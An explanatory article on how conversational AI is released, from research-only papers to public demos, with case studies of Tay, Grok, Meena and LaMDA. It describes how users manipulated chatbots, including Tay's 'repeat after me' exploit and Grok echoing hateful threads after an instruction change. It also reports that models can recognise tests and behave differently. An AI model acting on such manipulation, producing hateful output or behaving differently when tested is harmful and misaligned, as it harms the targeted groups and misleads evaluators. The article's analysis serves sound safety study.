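# Research-only and public release of conversational AI, and when an open demo is justified

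## What a research-only release is, and what changes when the public can chat

A chatbot, or conversational AI system, is a program that replies to a person's messages in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. Developers who train such a model must also decide who gets to talk to it. Some have published a paper and kept the chatbot to themselves. Others have put theirs on a web page for anyone to try, and a few have built products that a sizeable share of the world's population uses. A chatbot that behaves well enough with its developers' colleagues can still behave badly with the public, as much because of who those users are and how many there are as because of the model.

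A *research-only release* makes a model, or a paper about it, available for study but not for general use. In 2020, for example, Google published a paper about its chatbot Meena but didn't let anyone outside the company use it. An *open demo* is a chat page, run by the model's makers, where the public can talk to a research model. Meta put one up for its chatbot BlenderBot 3 in 2022. *Consumer deployment* means offering a chatbot to the general public as a product or service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. OpenAI reported more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

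Developers and policy groups do not use these terms consistently. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a framework from a coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups, puts demos under "research release", together with published techniques and modified versions of existing models. The category therefore covers both a paper with no chatbot and a demo page that anyone can visit. "Research preview" is vaguer still. Developers use it for releases they describe as unfinished and open to feedback, which may be available to a few approved partners or to the public.

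### From closed to open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options between keeping a model secret and giving it away into six levels, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. The lower half of the scale depends on access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

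| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer chooses to publish | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use a smaller or earlier version while the developer studies the risks | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type into an interface on the developer's servers and read the output | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes train the model further | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
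| Downloadable | Copy the weights, run them and alter them | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Inspect the training data and code as well | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

As a system moves down the table, outsiders can examine it more thoroughly and the developer loses control over what they do with it.

A staged release follows a schedule that the developer may not be able to keep. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest, and studied possible harms between releases. Stability AI planned something similar for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

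Solaiman also separates the level of access from who may have it. At the hosted, API and downloadable levels, a developer can admit everybody or use *gated access*, which admits only applicants it approves. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can revoke an approval later. Gating a download is much less reliable because an approved researcher can send the files to someone else, but it still makes the model harder to get.

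An open demo is hosted access to a model that anyone can use. It is a rather poor tool for scientists who want to know how the model works inside, because they can do little more than type prompts and read the replies, but it suits everyone else very well.

The boundaries between levels of openness are not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale with newer models. Solaiman gives BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research community, as an example of full openness, but the report places it one level lower because its licence restricts what people may do with it.

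### A chat page and a download are separate decisions

A group can release a chatbot by publishing its weights, by letting the public chat with it, or both. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical research group that wants to do both. (E2E stands for end-to-end, meaning that one network learns the whole step from message to reply.) The group wants to publish the weights so that other academics can reproduce its work, and to put up a small chat page so that people without technical training can get a sense of what the model can and cannot do.

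The developer stays in control of a chat page. It can set a minimum age, require a password, or close the page after a certain number of visitors. It can also log conversations, limit how many messages each person sends, block abusers, and take the page down if something goes wrong. When the developer fixes a fault, every user gets the fix.

None of this works for released weights. Download sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can take back the copies people have already made. People who have those copies can remove the safeguards by training the model a little further, and the developer cannot make them install a corrected version.

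A demo seems the cautious choice because it gives the developer more control than publishing the weights, but it also attracts a less expert audience. Running published weights used to require programming skill and hardware, and often still does. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that releasing a model is different from making it accessible. They report that the processors needed to run Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model cost at least $200,000, and those for DeepSeek v3 about $256,000. Smaller models run on a personal computer, but somebody still has to set them up. A chat page removes the expense and most of the need for skill, for curious and malicious users alike.

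Publishing a model's weights also affects whether the public can chat with it, because other companies can build a chat page on top of them, as they have for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek v3. A developer that publishes weights but declines to run a demo may therefore still have a model that the public can chat with, but it can't see for itself how people use the model on those pages.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that open weights might enable acute misuse of some models even with safeguards, while closed weights might, for other models, hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power. Whether withholding weights is the responsible choice therefore depends on the model, and a decision about offering a public chat page does not settle it.

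### Three ways a chatbot can do harm

Dinan and colleagues sort the harmful replies of chatbots into three kinds, and name two of them after famous programs.

In the *instigator* or *Tay effect*, the chatbot itself produces harmful content. Microsoft's Tay, launched and shut down in March 2016, produced a hateful message about feminists. Whether content is harmful can depend on who hears it. Another chatbot, Alana, read out a newspaper story claiming that Santa Claus was definitely dead, which would upset a six-year-old but not an adult.

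The *yea-sayer* or *ELIZA effect* occurs when a chatbot goes along with something harmful a user types. ELIZA was an early program that gave an illusion of understanding by turning its users' phrases back on them. Researchers testing Zo, a later Microsoft chatbot, typed that women exaggerate their problems at work, and Zo replied "Heck women" with a sad face.

Dinan and colleagues call unsafe advice in a dangerous situation the *impostor effect*. Their example comes from a 2018 experiment with voice assistants. A participant told Apple's Siri about taking the opioid OxyContin for back pain, mentioned going out that night, and asked how many drinks were all right. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the participant concluded that drinking was safe until then. The researchers classed the potential harm of this mistake as death. The participant had taken Siri's response as medical advice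 although it contained none, which suggests that people can treat a chatbot as an expert even when it doesn't claim to be one.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Removing abusive text from the training data reduces the abuse that a chatbot produces unprompted. It does much less to prevent harmful agreement and bad advice, because those replies may be harmful only in context. For example, "I agree with you" is harmless after a remark about the weather but not after an abusive one. Developers therefore often add a *safety classifier*, a separate model that labels messages as safe or unsafe so that the system can block the unsafe ones. A classifier that reads only the chatbot's messages will still miss many harmful replies.

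### Why exposure makes failures more frequent or more serious

All of these failures can happen in a laboratory. What the public adds, to begin with, is a very large number of conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model does not always answer the same message in the same way, so that each message $i$ has some probability $p_i$ of drawing out a given bad reply. Over $n$ messages, the chance of at least one such reply is

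$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Suppose every $p_i$ is one in a million. A thousand test messages would then have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a million messages from the public to the same model would have about a 63% chance of producing it. A billion messages would produce around a thousand bad replies on average.

Real probabilities vary far more than that, and the few most dangerous messages often account for much of the risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a harmful request while keeping its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Seeing no harmful answers to a few dozen test questions is therefore weak evidence about what the public will get. Jones and colleagues show that developers can do better by measuring the small probabilities directly and extrapolating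 from the largest. When they used 900 messages to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. But their method assumes that the test messages resemble those the public will send, and a developer who has never had public users can only guess what those will be.

Members of the public also differ from the testers. They are *untrusted users*, meaning that the developer does not know their identities, intentions or vulnerabilities. Dinan and colleagues cite an estimate that between 5 and 30 percent of what users type to chatbots is abusive, and some users deliberately try to provoke bad output. Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) add in *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* that a user can steer the chatbot over many turns into exchanges the developer never tested.

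Other users are vulnerable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to measure. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that the first figure meant about 1.2 million people a week, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. If the same share held for a demo with ten thousand weekly visitors, about fifteen of them would show these signs each week, while a test among a hundred colleagues would probably include no one who did.

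Many healthy users believe too much of what they read. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's results without enough scrutiny, even when something contradicts them. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* cites early findings that reliance on AI tools encourages this bias. A model's makers know where it goes wrong, but a first-time user has only its fluent prose to judge it by.

Some chatbots learn from what users type, so those users can change how the system responds to later users. These chatbots can also repeat private messages in replies to strangers. Dinan and colleagues note that the commercial chatbot Lee-Luda faced accusations of exposing its users' personal information.

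Finally, failures in a public release can spread to people who never used the chatbot. A tester who gets a vile reply records it in a spreadsheet, but a member of the public may share a screenshot, which the developer cannot retract by closing the page. Bergman and colleagues list damage to the releasing organisation's reputation among the risks, and a university or a company's research department would understandably worry about that even where the direct harm is slight.

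### What a developer loses by keeping the public out

The most tangible loss is realistic data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes three weaknesses in the tests developers usually run before a release: they cover too little, they use unrepresentative questions, and models can often recognise them as tests and behave differently. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, instead took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut them off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply.

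When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed. The method also made serious errors, such as estimating one misbehaviour of GPT-5.4 at 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the true rate was 35.2. It is still a considerable advantage, but only a developer that already has users can benefit from it fully. Others can use public collections of chats, which gave weaker but still useful predictions.

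Restricting access also limits outside scrutiny. Only the developer can study a fully closed model, and it may have the same blind spots when studying the model as when building it. Choosing a few outside experts helps, but Solaiman and colleagues caution that a developer who picks them by specialism may pass over the person who would have found something nobody expected. Public access lets more people look for flaws, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them.

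With a research-only release, the public loses a chance to learn what these systems are like. Dinan and colleagues consider public education a legitimate purpose for a demo, apart from any data it collects. Someone who has watched a chatbot confidently state a falsehood has learned something about chatbots that they are unlikely to learn from a technical paper, which most people will never open.

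## Tay, 2016: a chatbot that hostile users turned within a day

Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Anyone with an account could tweet at it, and it replied in the style of a 19-year-old American. About 16 hours later, Microsoft took it down because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) described Tay as a research project by Microsoft's research arm and Bing search team. Tay was close to an open demo, except that it ran on another company's website and everybody could read the conversations.

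Microsoft had some reason to think Tay's launch would go well. Since 2014 it had run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China, where millions of people talked to it, apparently without a major incident. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites a newspaper report that users often turned to XiaoIce when they had lost a job or were heartbroken. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, wrote in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) that the company had also built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay beforehand.

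XiaoIce's record was weaker evidence of how Tay would fare on Twitter than it seemed. People who message a chatbot for companionship have little reason to make it say something vile, whereas a Twitter user who did so had an audience. The user studies probably had a similar weakness, since people who volunteer for a company's study tend to cooperate.

Users soon began sending Tay insults and slogans from online political quarrels, and its replies became offensive too. Microsoft started deleting the worst ones. By the time Microsoft suspended the account, Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, or about 100 times a minute. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It tweeted about smoking cannabis, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft never brought Tay back after that,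 and released a successor, Zo, that December.

### What is known about how it happened

Users may have done several different things to Tay, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. The usual summary, that Twitter taught Tay to be racist, does not distinguish between them.

It is well documented that Tay would tweet whatever users typed after "repeat after me", and many of its inflammatory tweets came from this trick. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether programmers built the feature in or Tay picked it up. Public Radio Tulsa (2016) reported that developers usually teach chatbots not to repeat words such as "Hitler" or "genocide", and that Tay apparently had no such safeguard. Tay did have filters of some kind, since it gave safe, canned answers when users brought up Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014. Microsoft had evidently thought about sensitive topics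 but not enough about users who would dictate the text.

It is much less clear that Tay learned anything from its attackers. Microsoft's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* described Tay as first parroting offensive remarks and then generating its own. Some of the worst replies were not copies, such as Tay's answer that the Holocaust was made up when a user asked whether it had happened. But a chatbot could produce that sentence because of text it had absorbed before the launch, that day's tweets, or the wording of the question. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* treats the reply as word association, drawn from Tay's training material and from what it encountered afterwards, and cautions that a post-mortem can reveal only so much.

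Tay's tweets also fit poorly with a steady conversion. It posted hateful remarks about feminists, but International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reproduces a tweet saying "i love feminism now". A system whose replies depend mostly on the message it is answering would behave this way. However, Microsoft's staff may have written some of the kinder tweets, since reporters noticed several nearly identical replies supporting gender equality.

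The tweets show that users provoked Tay on purpose, but it is harder to establish whether they organised the attack together. Microsoft first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", and Lee then wrote of a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability, without saying how many people took part. Other writers also described concerted trolling, but Microsoft had an obvious interest in this explanation, because a coordinated attack seems harder to foresee than many users independently deciding to provoke Tay.

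Tay posted its replies publicly, which may have mattered most. Public replies gave people a reason to attack the chatbot and let them copy what had worked for others.

### Whether Microsoft should have planned for it

Lee accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argued that this understated the mistake. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. In their view, such software always has a vulnerability of this sort, so its developers should expect trouble even when they cannot predict its form.

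Their argument depends on a contrast with ordinary software. A company normally releases the same code it tested, and when something goes wrong, an engineer can usually trace the error to a particular part of that code. A program that keeps learning soon differs from the version the company tested, and engineers may be unable to tell which interaction caused a fault or how to remove it.

Miller and colleagues argued that Microsoft should have begun with volunteers in a controlled setting, regulated what they typed to Tay, and recorded how it changed. They also wanted something like the review boards that vet university experiments on people, and thought such a board would probably have objected to Tay. At a minimum, they argued, Microsoft should have had people watch Tay closely enough during its first 24 hours to keep offensive tweets from appearing. Attackers who never saw a result would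 probably have assumed their efforts had failed.

That demand was reasonable even for an account that tweeted 100 times a minute. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each tweet could clear twelve a minute, so nine people at a time could have kept up with the average rate. Microsoft could have afforded that for a day, or made Tay tweet less.

Microsoft shut Tay down quickly, but Miller and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the company had reacted to the tweets or to the public's complaints about them.

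Their emphasis on learning is the weaker part of their case. The "repeat after me" trick accounts for many of the tweets, and it would have worked on a chatbot that never changed. Their practical advice still holds, since developers of a fixed chatbot should also expect attacks and watch for them. But a trial with volunteers would not have been enough unless some of them had tried to break the chatbot.

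### A test with four kinds of user

By 2021 researchers had begun to put such attempts into standard tests. Dinan and colleagues assembled one from existing collections of messages, and cited both Tay and the argument of Miller and colleagues as the reason for including deliberate attacks. It has four settings with 180 inputs each:

- Safe inputs came from chats between paid workers whose instructions were to be pleasant and avoid offensive language.
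- Real-world noise consisted of ordinary tweets.
- Unsafe inputs were messages that people had labelled as unsafe, such as a threat involving a gun.
- Adversarial inputs came from conversations in which paid workers tried to goad a chatbot into unsafe language.

Each chatbot wrote one reply to each input, and three automatic tools checked the replies. One searched for entries on a list of offensive words. Another was a safety classifier trained to recognise messages that are "not OK" to send to a friendly stranger online. The third, Perspective API, scored toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted replies that scored above 0.5.

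The researchers tested two sizes of BlenderBot, Meta's research chatbot; DialoGPT, a model trained for conversation; GPT-2; and Kuki, an older kind of chatbot that works mainly from hand-written rules. The table shows the share of replies that at least one tool flagged.

| Chatbot | Safe | Real-world noise | Unsafe | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 90 million weights | 1.11% | 16.67% | 18.89% | 19.44% |
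| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion weights | 2.78% | 15.00% | 28.33% | 23.33% |
| DialoGPT | 8.89% | 13.33% | 44.44% | 19.44% |
| GPT-2 | 12.78% | 11.11% | 40.56% | 36.11% |
| Kuki | 6.11% | 9.44% | 26.67% | 9.44% |

DialoGPT gave 16 flagged replies out of 180 on safe input and 80 on unsafe input, while the larger BlenderBot gave 5 and 51. The chatbots did not learn anything between the two settings, so the difference comes from the input. A developer who had tested the larger BlenderBot only on safe input would have expected about a tenth as many flagged replies as it gave on unsafe input.

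A chatbot can also produce flagged replies when users are not hostile. The smaller BlenderBot had 2 flagged replies on the paid workers' chats and 30 on ordinary tweets. This suggests that testing a chatbot on colleagues can miss problems that appear once it is open to the public, although GPT-2 did slightly better on the tweets.

Four of the five chatbots scored lower on adversarial input than on plainly unsafe input, which seems backwards. Dinan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the attackers' language was subtler. In one conversation, the attacker complains about a woman, remarks that people like her "steal oxygen", and then asks how the chatbot would get rid of her. A chatbot that misses the implication may give a harmless reply by luck, or an appalling one that the tools would miss because it contains no offensive word. The scores don't distinguish these cases, so DialoGPT's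 fall from 44.44% to 19.44% is not evidence that it coped well with attackers.

The tools were inaccurate enough to make the second explanation plausible. Dinan and colleagues checked them against 500 messages from adversarial conversations that people had labelled. The word list found 6.91% of the unsafe messages, Perspective API 34.56%, and the safety classifier 49.31%. The word list's overall accuracy was 59.4%, while calling every message safe would have scored about 57%. Roughly three in ten of the messages the classifier flagged were safe. In the main test, it flagged a chatbot's remark that it was "more of a whiskey guy". The percentages in the table are therefore better for comparing settings than for estimating how often these chatbots gave unsafe replies.

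A companion test for agreement with prejudiced statements had a similar problem. More than half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and then agreed with the prejudice, but one of the tools treated the word "don't" as a sign of disagreement.

Kuki and GPT-2 also showed Tay's best-documented weakness, repeating what users said. The Kuki replies that all three tools flagged often repeated some or all of the user's message. GPT-2 answered one crude insult by repeating it almost word for word.

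These results describe chatbots from 2021 and earlier. Current models are far more capable and much more thoroughly trained to refuse, so the percentages are not good estimates for a chatbot released today.

### Grok, July 2025

Nine years after Tay, Grok, a much stronger chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed on the same website, by then called X. Users summon Grok by typing "@grok" in a post, and it replies in public. On 8 July 2025, it posted a series of antisemitic messages. Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, reported that some praised Adolf Hitler. In others, Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

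xAI published an explanation on 12 July, which *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code outside the language model had added a set of discarded instructions to those that Grok normally received. xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, so the fault lasted roughly as long as Tay did.

xAI's engineers experimented with Grok's instructions and traced the cause to three lines, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, the three lines together led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful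 ones, when it should have refused.

By this account, Grok adapted to its users only within a conversation. Nothing it read on 8 July changed the model's weights. The nearest equivalent in Dinan and colleagues' test is a fixed model giving worse replies to worse input. Like Tay, Grok posted publicly, and its private version offers a rough comparison. xAI said no other service using its models was affected, and users had reported that private Grok was behaving normally. But the public bot also had the faulty instructions, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from having an audience.

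xAI did not report a "repeat after me" command, and it did not claim that there had been a coordinated attack. It gave "increased abusive usage" as its reason for switching the bot off, but blamed its own update for making the abuse work. Musk put more of the emphasis on users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* quotes a post of 9 July in which he called the bot "too compliant to user prompts". Many of the examples in circulation were certainly the work of people trying to get a shocking reply. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, warned that they were cherry-picked and that a post could contain invisible instructions, while still judging the behaviour extremely bad.

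xAI also said that it normally tests Grok before a release, including against the range of personas found on X. The discarded instructions arrived unexpectedly, so the bot that went live on 7 July was probably not one that xAI had tested. Miller and colleagues worried about software that changes by learning, but an ordinary update can open the same gap between what a company tests and what the public uses. The company's first response also suggests that a basic safeguard was missing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI announced that it had now acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

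Three lines of instructions may not explain everything. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Before the full explanation appeared, thezvi was confident that adding such a line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar, and suspected that xAI had also retrained the model. Musk posted on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the instructions but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*. This is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the model. Most plausibly, the instructions triggered the episode and the model's training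 made it as bad as it was.

That leaves open whether Grok learned from hostile users more slowly. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists a post of 21 June 2025 in which Musk invited users to reply with "divisive facts" for Grok's training. The journalist Max Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, relayed speculation that xAI had trained the July version on those replies. Nobody has published evidence that it did, and xAI's explanation does not mention them. Training on what hostile users type is a risk in its own right, which Meta deliberately took with BlenderBot 3.

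Users can also influence a chatbot through what they publish about it. A few days later, xAI found that its next version, Grok 4, searched the web when someone asked for its surname. According to the company's statement (quoted in Willison, 2025), the search returned the viral "MechaHitler" meme, and Grok 4 gave that as its answer.

Outside this episode, Grok rarely posted anything so extreme, though it still copied its users' tone. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025 for *@GrokSet*. An automatic classifier flagged 0.09% of Grok's replies as toxic. The researchers read the flagged replies and found that most followed a user's request to play a character or matched a user's own profanity.

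Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, and found that it answered about 62% of such requests over three months. Even at the low rate of 0.09%, Grok would produce about 4,000 toxic replies a week if that rate held for all those answers. Few people would see most of them, since half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after two days.

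The true rate is probably higher, because Migliarini and colleagues could not collect posts that had already disappeared. Their collection period includes 8 July, but xAI had been deleting Grok's attacks on people's identity, and the classifier found none in the collected replies.

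## Meena and LaMDA, 2020–2023: Google keeps its chatbots from the public

Google was much more cautious than Microsoft had been with Tay. It announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a larger successor, LaMDA, in 2021, but the public could not talk freely to a Google chatbot of this kind until March 2023.

### Meena

*Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) presented Meena, a chatbot not limited to one subject. It had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. In one published chat, it claimed that a cow had gone to Harvard to study "Bovine sciences" and added that "Horses go to Hayvard".

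In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) measured Meena's quality by paying workers to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks. The final score was the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. Meena scored 79%, people scored 86%, and Mitsuku, the chatbot later renamed Kuki, scored 56%.

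Neither question concerned safety. Adiwardana and colleagues never encouraged people to chat with Meena adversarially, and a safety classifier removed potentially toxic replies before the testers saw them. The 79% score therefore didn't show how Meena would respond to people like those who had attacked Tay.

Meena might also have responded badly to vulnerable users. In a conversation that the researchers picked out as a bad case of repetition, a user tells an earlier version of Meena that they are "quite depressed" and asks for a lame joke. Meena tells one about a farmer who has lost his tractor and, a little later, one about a scarecrow who was "outstanding in his field", then repeats that punchline again and again. The researchers fixed most of the repetition with a simple rule, but nobody had tested how Meena would respond to a user who really was depressed.

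Adiwardana and Luong wrote that safety and bias were a key focus for Google and that, given the challenges, it was "not currently releasing an external research demo" of Meena. They added that Google was still assessing the risks and benefits of publishing the model's weights, and might do so in the coming months to help other researchers. MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* called the lack of a demo "probably a good thing" and reminded readers of Tay.

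Google had published no evidence that Meena was safe, so keeping it off the web was reasonable. But Google didn't say what evidence would be enough to release it, which makes it hard to judge whether the company's later decisions followed from progress on safety.

### What other researchers could not check

Google did not publish Meena's weights in the months that followed either. Dinan and colleagues noted in 2021 that this made the Meena experiments hard to reproduce.

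In April 2020 Facebook, as Meta was then called, published BlenderBot, a chatbot with up to 9.4 billion weights, and wanted to compare it with Meena. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) complained that Google had not released the model, its standard set of test conversations, or the exact wording of the question it put to its raters. But Google had published about 100 of Meena's chats, so Facebook showed people a Meena chat beside a BlenderBot chat and asked which speaker they would rather talk to at length. BlenderBot won 75% to 25% on that question, and 65% to 35% when people were asked which speaker sounded more human.

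This comparison was a poor substitute for testing both chatbots under the same conditions. Google employees had held the Meena conversations and knew which chatbot they were talking to, since some typed "Hi Meena!", while Facebook had used paid workers. Some of BlenderBot's advantage may have come from this difference in who was talking to each chatbot, and nobody outside Google could rerun the experiment to find out.

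Facebook AI's *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot* (2020) argued that progress depends on reproducibility, and that researchers can fully understand what a model can do only if it is released. The argument suited Facebook, which was announcing that it had beaten Google, but the company also published its own weights and code, despite BlenderBot's known faults. When Roller and colleagues gave their smallest model conversations from Reddit, a safety classifier flagged 9.5% of its replies, and they warned that users could still provoke it.

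Other researchers could then study those faults. Dinan and colleagues later tested five chatbots, including BlenderBot but not Meena, on hostile messages. Google had withheld Meena over safety concerns, so outsiders could not investigate how safe it was.

That is a good argument for giving researchers the model, but a weak one for an open demo, because Google could have given approved laboratories the weights, or unrestricted access to a fixed version, without opening a chat page to the public.

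### How Google measured LaMDA's safety

Google reported far more about safety for Meena's successor, LaMDA (Language Models for Dialog Applications), than it had for Meena. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a family of models with up to 137 billion weights, about 50 times as many as Meena.

Google's researchers began by setting rules for LaMDA's replies, which should not create a risk of harm, treat groups of people unjustly, or spread harmful misinformation. The detailed rules classed slurs and instructions for violence as unsafe, along with medical claims, investment advice, and opinions likely to cause strong disagreement.

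Paid workers and Google employees then held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Some chatted naturally, some raised sensitive topics, and others deliberately tried to make it break the rules. Three raters judged each reply, which counted as safe only if at least two of them found no violation of each rule. The researchers set aside 1,458 turns from the adversarial conversations for testing.

They used the remaining ratings for *fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This trained LaMDA to predict how raters would judge its replies, so in effect it contained its own safety classifier. When a user sent a message, the model generated several candidate replies, scored each for safety, and discarded those below a threshold. It then picked the most sensible, specific and interesting of the rest.

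The second measurement concerned facts. A language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so Thoppilan and colleagues defined *groundedness* as

$$\frac{\text{replies whose claims about the world have support in an authoritative source}}{\text{all replies that make claims about the world}}$$

A grounded reply can still be wrong if its source is wrong, but a user can check it. To raise the score, the researchers trained LaMDA to draft a reply, send queries to a search engine, calculator and translator, and revise the draft using the results. In one example, LaMDA first wrote that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, which is very unlikely because her first solo exhibitions came after most of his career. After two searches, the final reply mentioned her Japanese flower arranging and included a link.

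The table shows the percentage of replies that raters judged safe on the adversarial test and, for a separate set of 784 turns about many subjects, the percentage that were grounded.

| Model | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, before fine-tuning | 84.8% | 45.0% |
| 2 billion weights, after fine-tuning | 93.8% | 53.0% |
| 137 billion weights, before fine-tuning | 88.0% | 57.9% |
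| 137 billion weights, after fine-tuning for quality and safety | 94.6% | 67.9% |
| 137 billion weights, after all fine-tuning | 95.2% | 73.2% |

Making LaMDA nearly 70 times larger raised safety by only about three percentage points. Fine-tuning raised it much more, and the small fine-tuned model was safer than the large one without fine-tuning. For the largest model, fine-tuning cut unsafe replies from 12% to 4.8% of the 1,458 test replies. The ratings used for fine-tuning amounted to less than 0.001% of the text LaMDA had already learned from.

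A public chatbot that failed on one in 21 provocative messages would still have failed very often. More than a quarter of LaMDA's factual replies also lacked support. When it played Mount Everest and answered questions about the mountain, about 30% of its replies contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source.

The failure rate with the public could have been higher or lower. Most users are less hostile than the people in the adversarial test, but those people came from the same pool that produced the training examples, and strangers might invent other attacks. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that most of their participants found common problems and missed rare ones. All participants were in the United States. The single score also counted mild and dangerous lapses equally and left out harms that develop slowly, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot.

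The researchers did not think LaMDA was ready for general use. They called it a recipe that could "eventually produce production-ready versions for specific applications", and suggested that different applications might need different levels of safety. A music recommender, for instance, would presumably need fewer precautions than a chatbot that answers questions on any topic.

They also warned that people treat human-like systems as human even when they know better. A few months later, this happened inside Google. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had spent months testing LaMDA, concluded that it might be sentient and published about 20 pages of conversation with it, as Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy* recounts. Google insisted that LaMDA was not sentient. Keeping the chatbot inside the company had not stopped a tester from forming this belief or publishing the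 transcript. But because the public could not use LaMDA, readers had to judge it from conversations chosen by one side of the dispute.

### AI Test Kitchen

In May 2022 Google announced AI Test Kitchen, an app that was a compromise between a closed model and an open demo. Thousands of Google employees had already tried it. According to Quartz, academics, researchers and policymakers would get access next, by invitation only. In August Google opened a waiting list to the American public and began admitting people gradually (9to5Google, *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts*). New Zealand followed in October.

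Those who got in could not simply chat with LaMDA. The app offered three activities:

- "Imagine It" described a place that the user named. Engadget's *Google’s AI Test Kitchen lets you experiment with its natural language model* described a demonstration in which the deepest part of the ocean produced a paragraph about a submarine in the Mariana Trench.
- "List It" broke a goal, such as learning the ukulele, into smaller tasks.
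- "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)" held an open-ended conversation about dogs, and tried to return to dogs when the user changed the subject.

The waiting list limited how many people could use LaMDA, and the three activities limited what they could easily ask it. Google could relax either restriction without relaxing the other.

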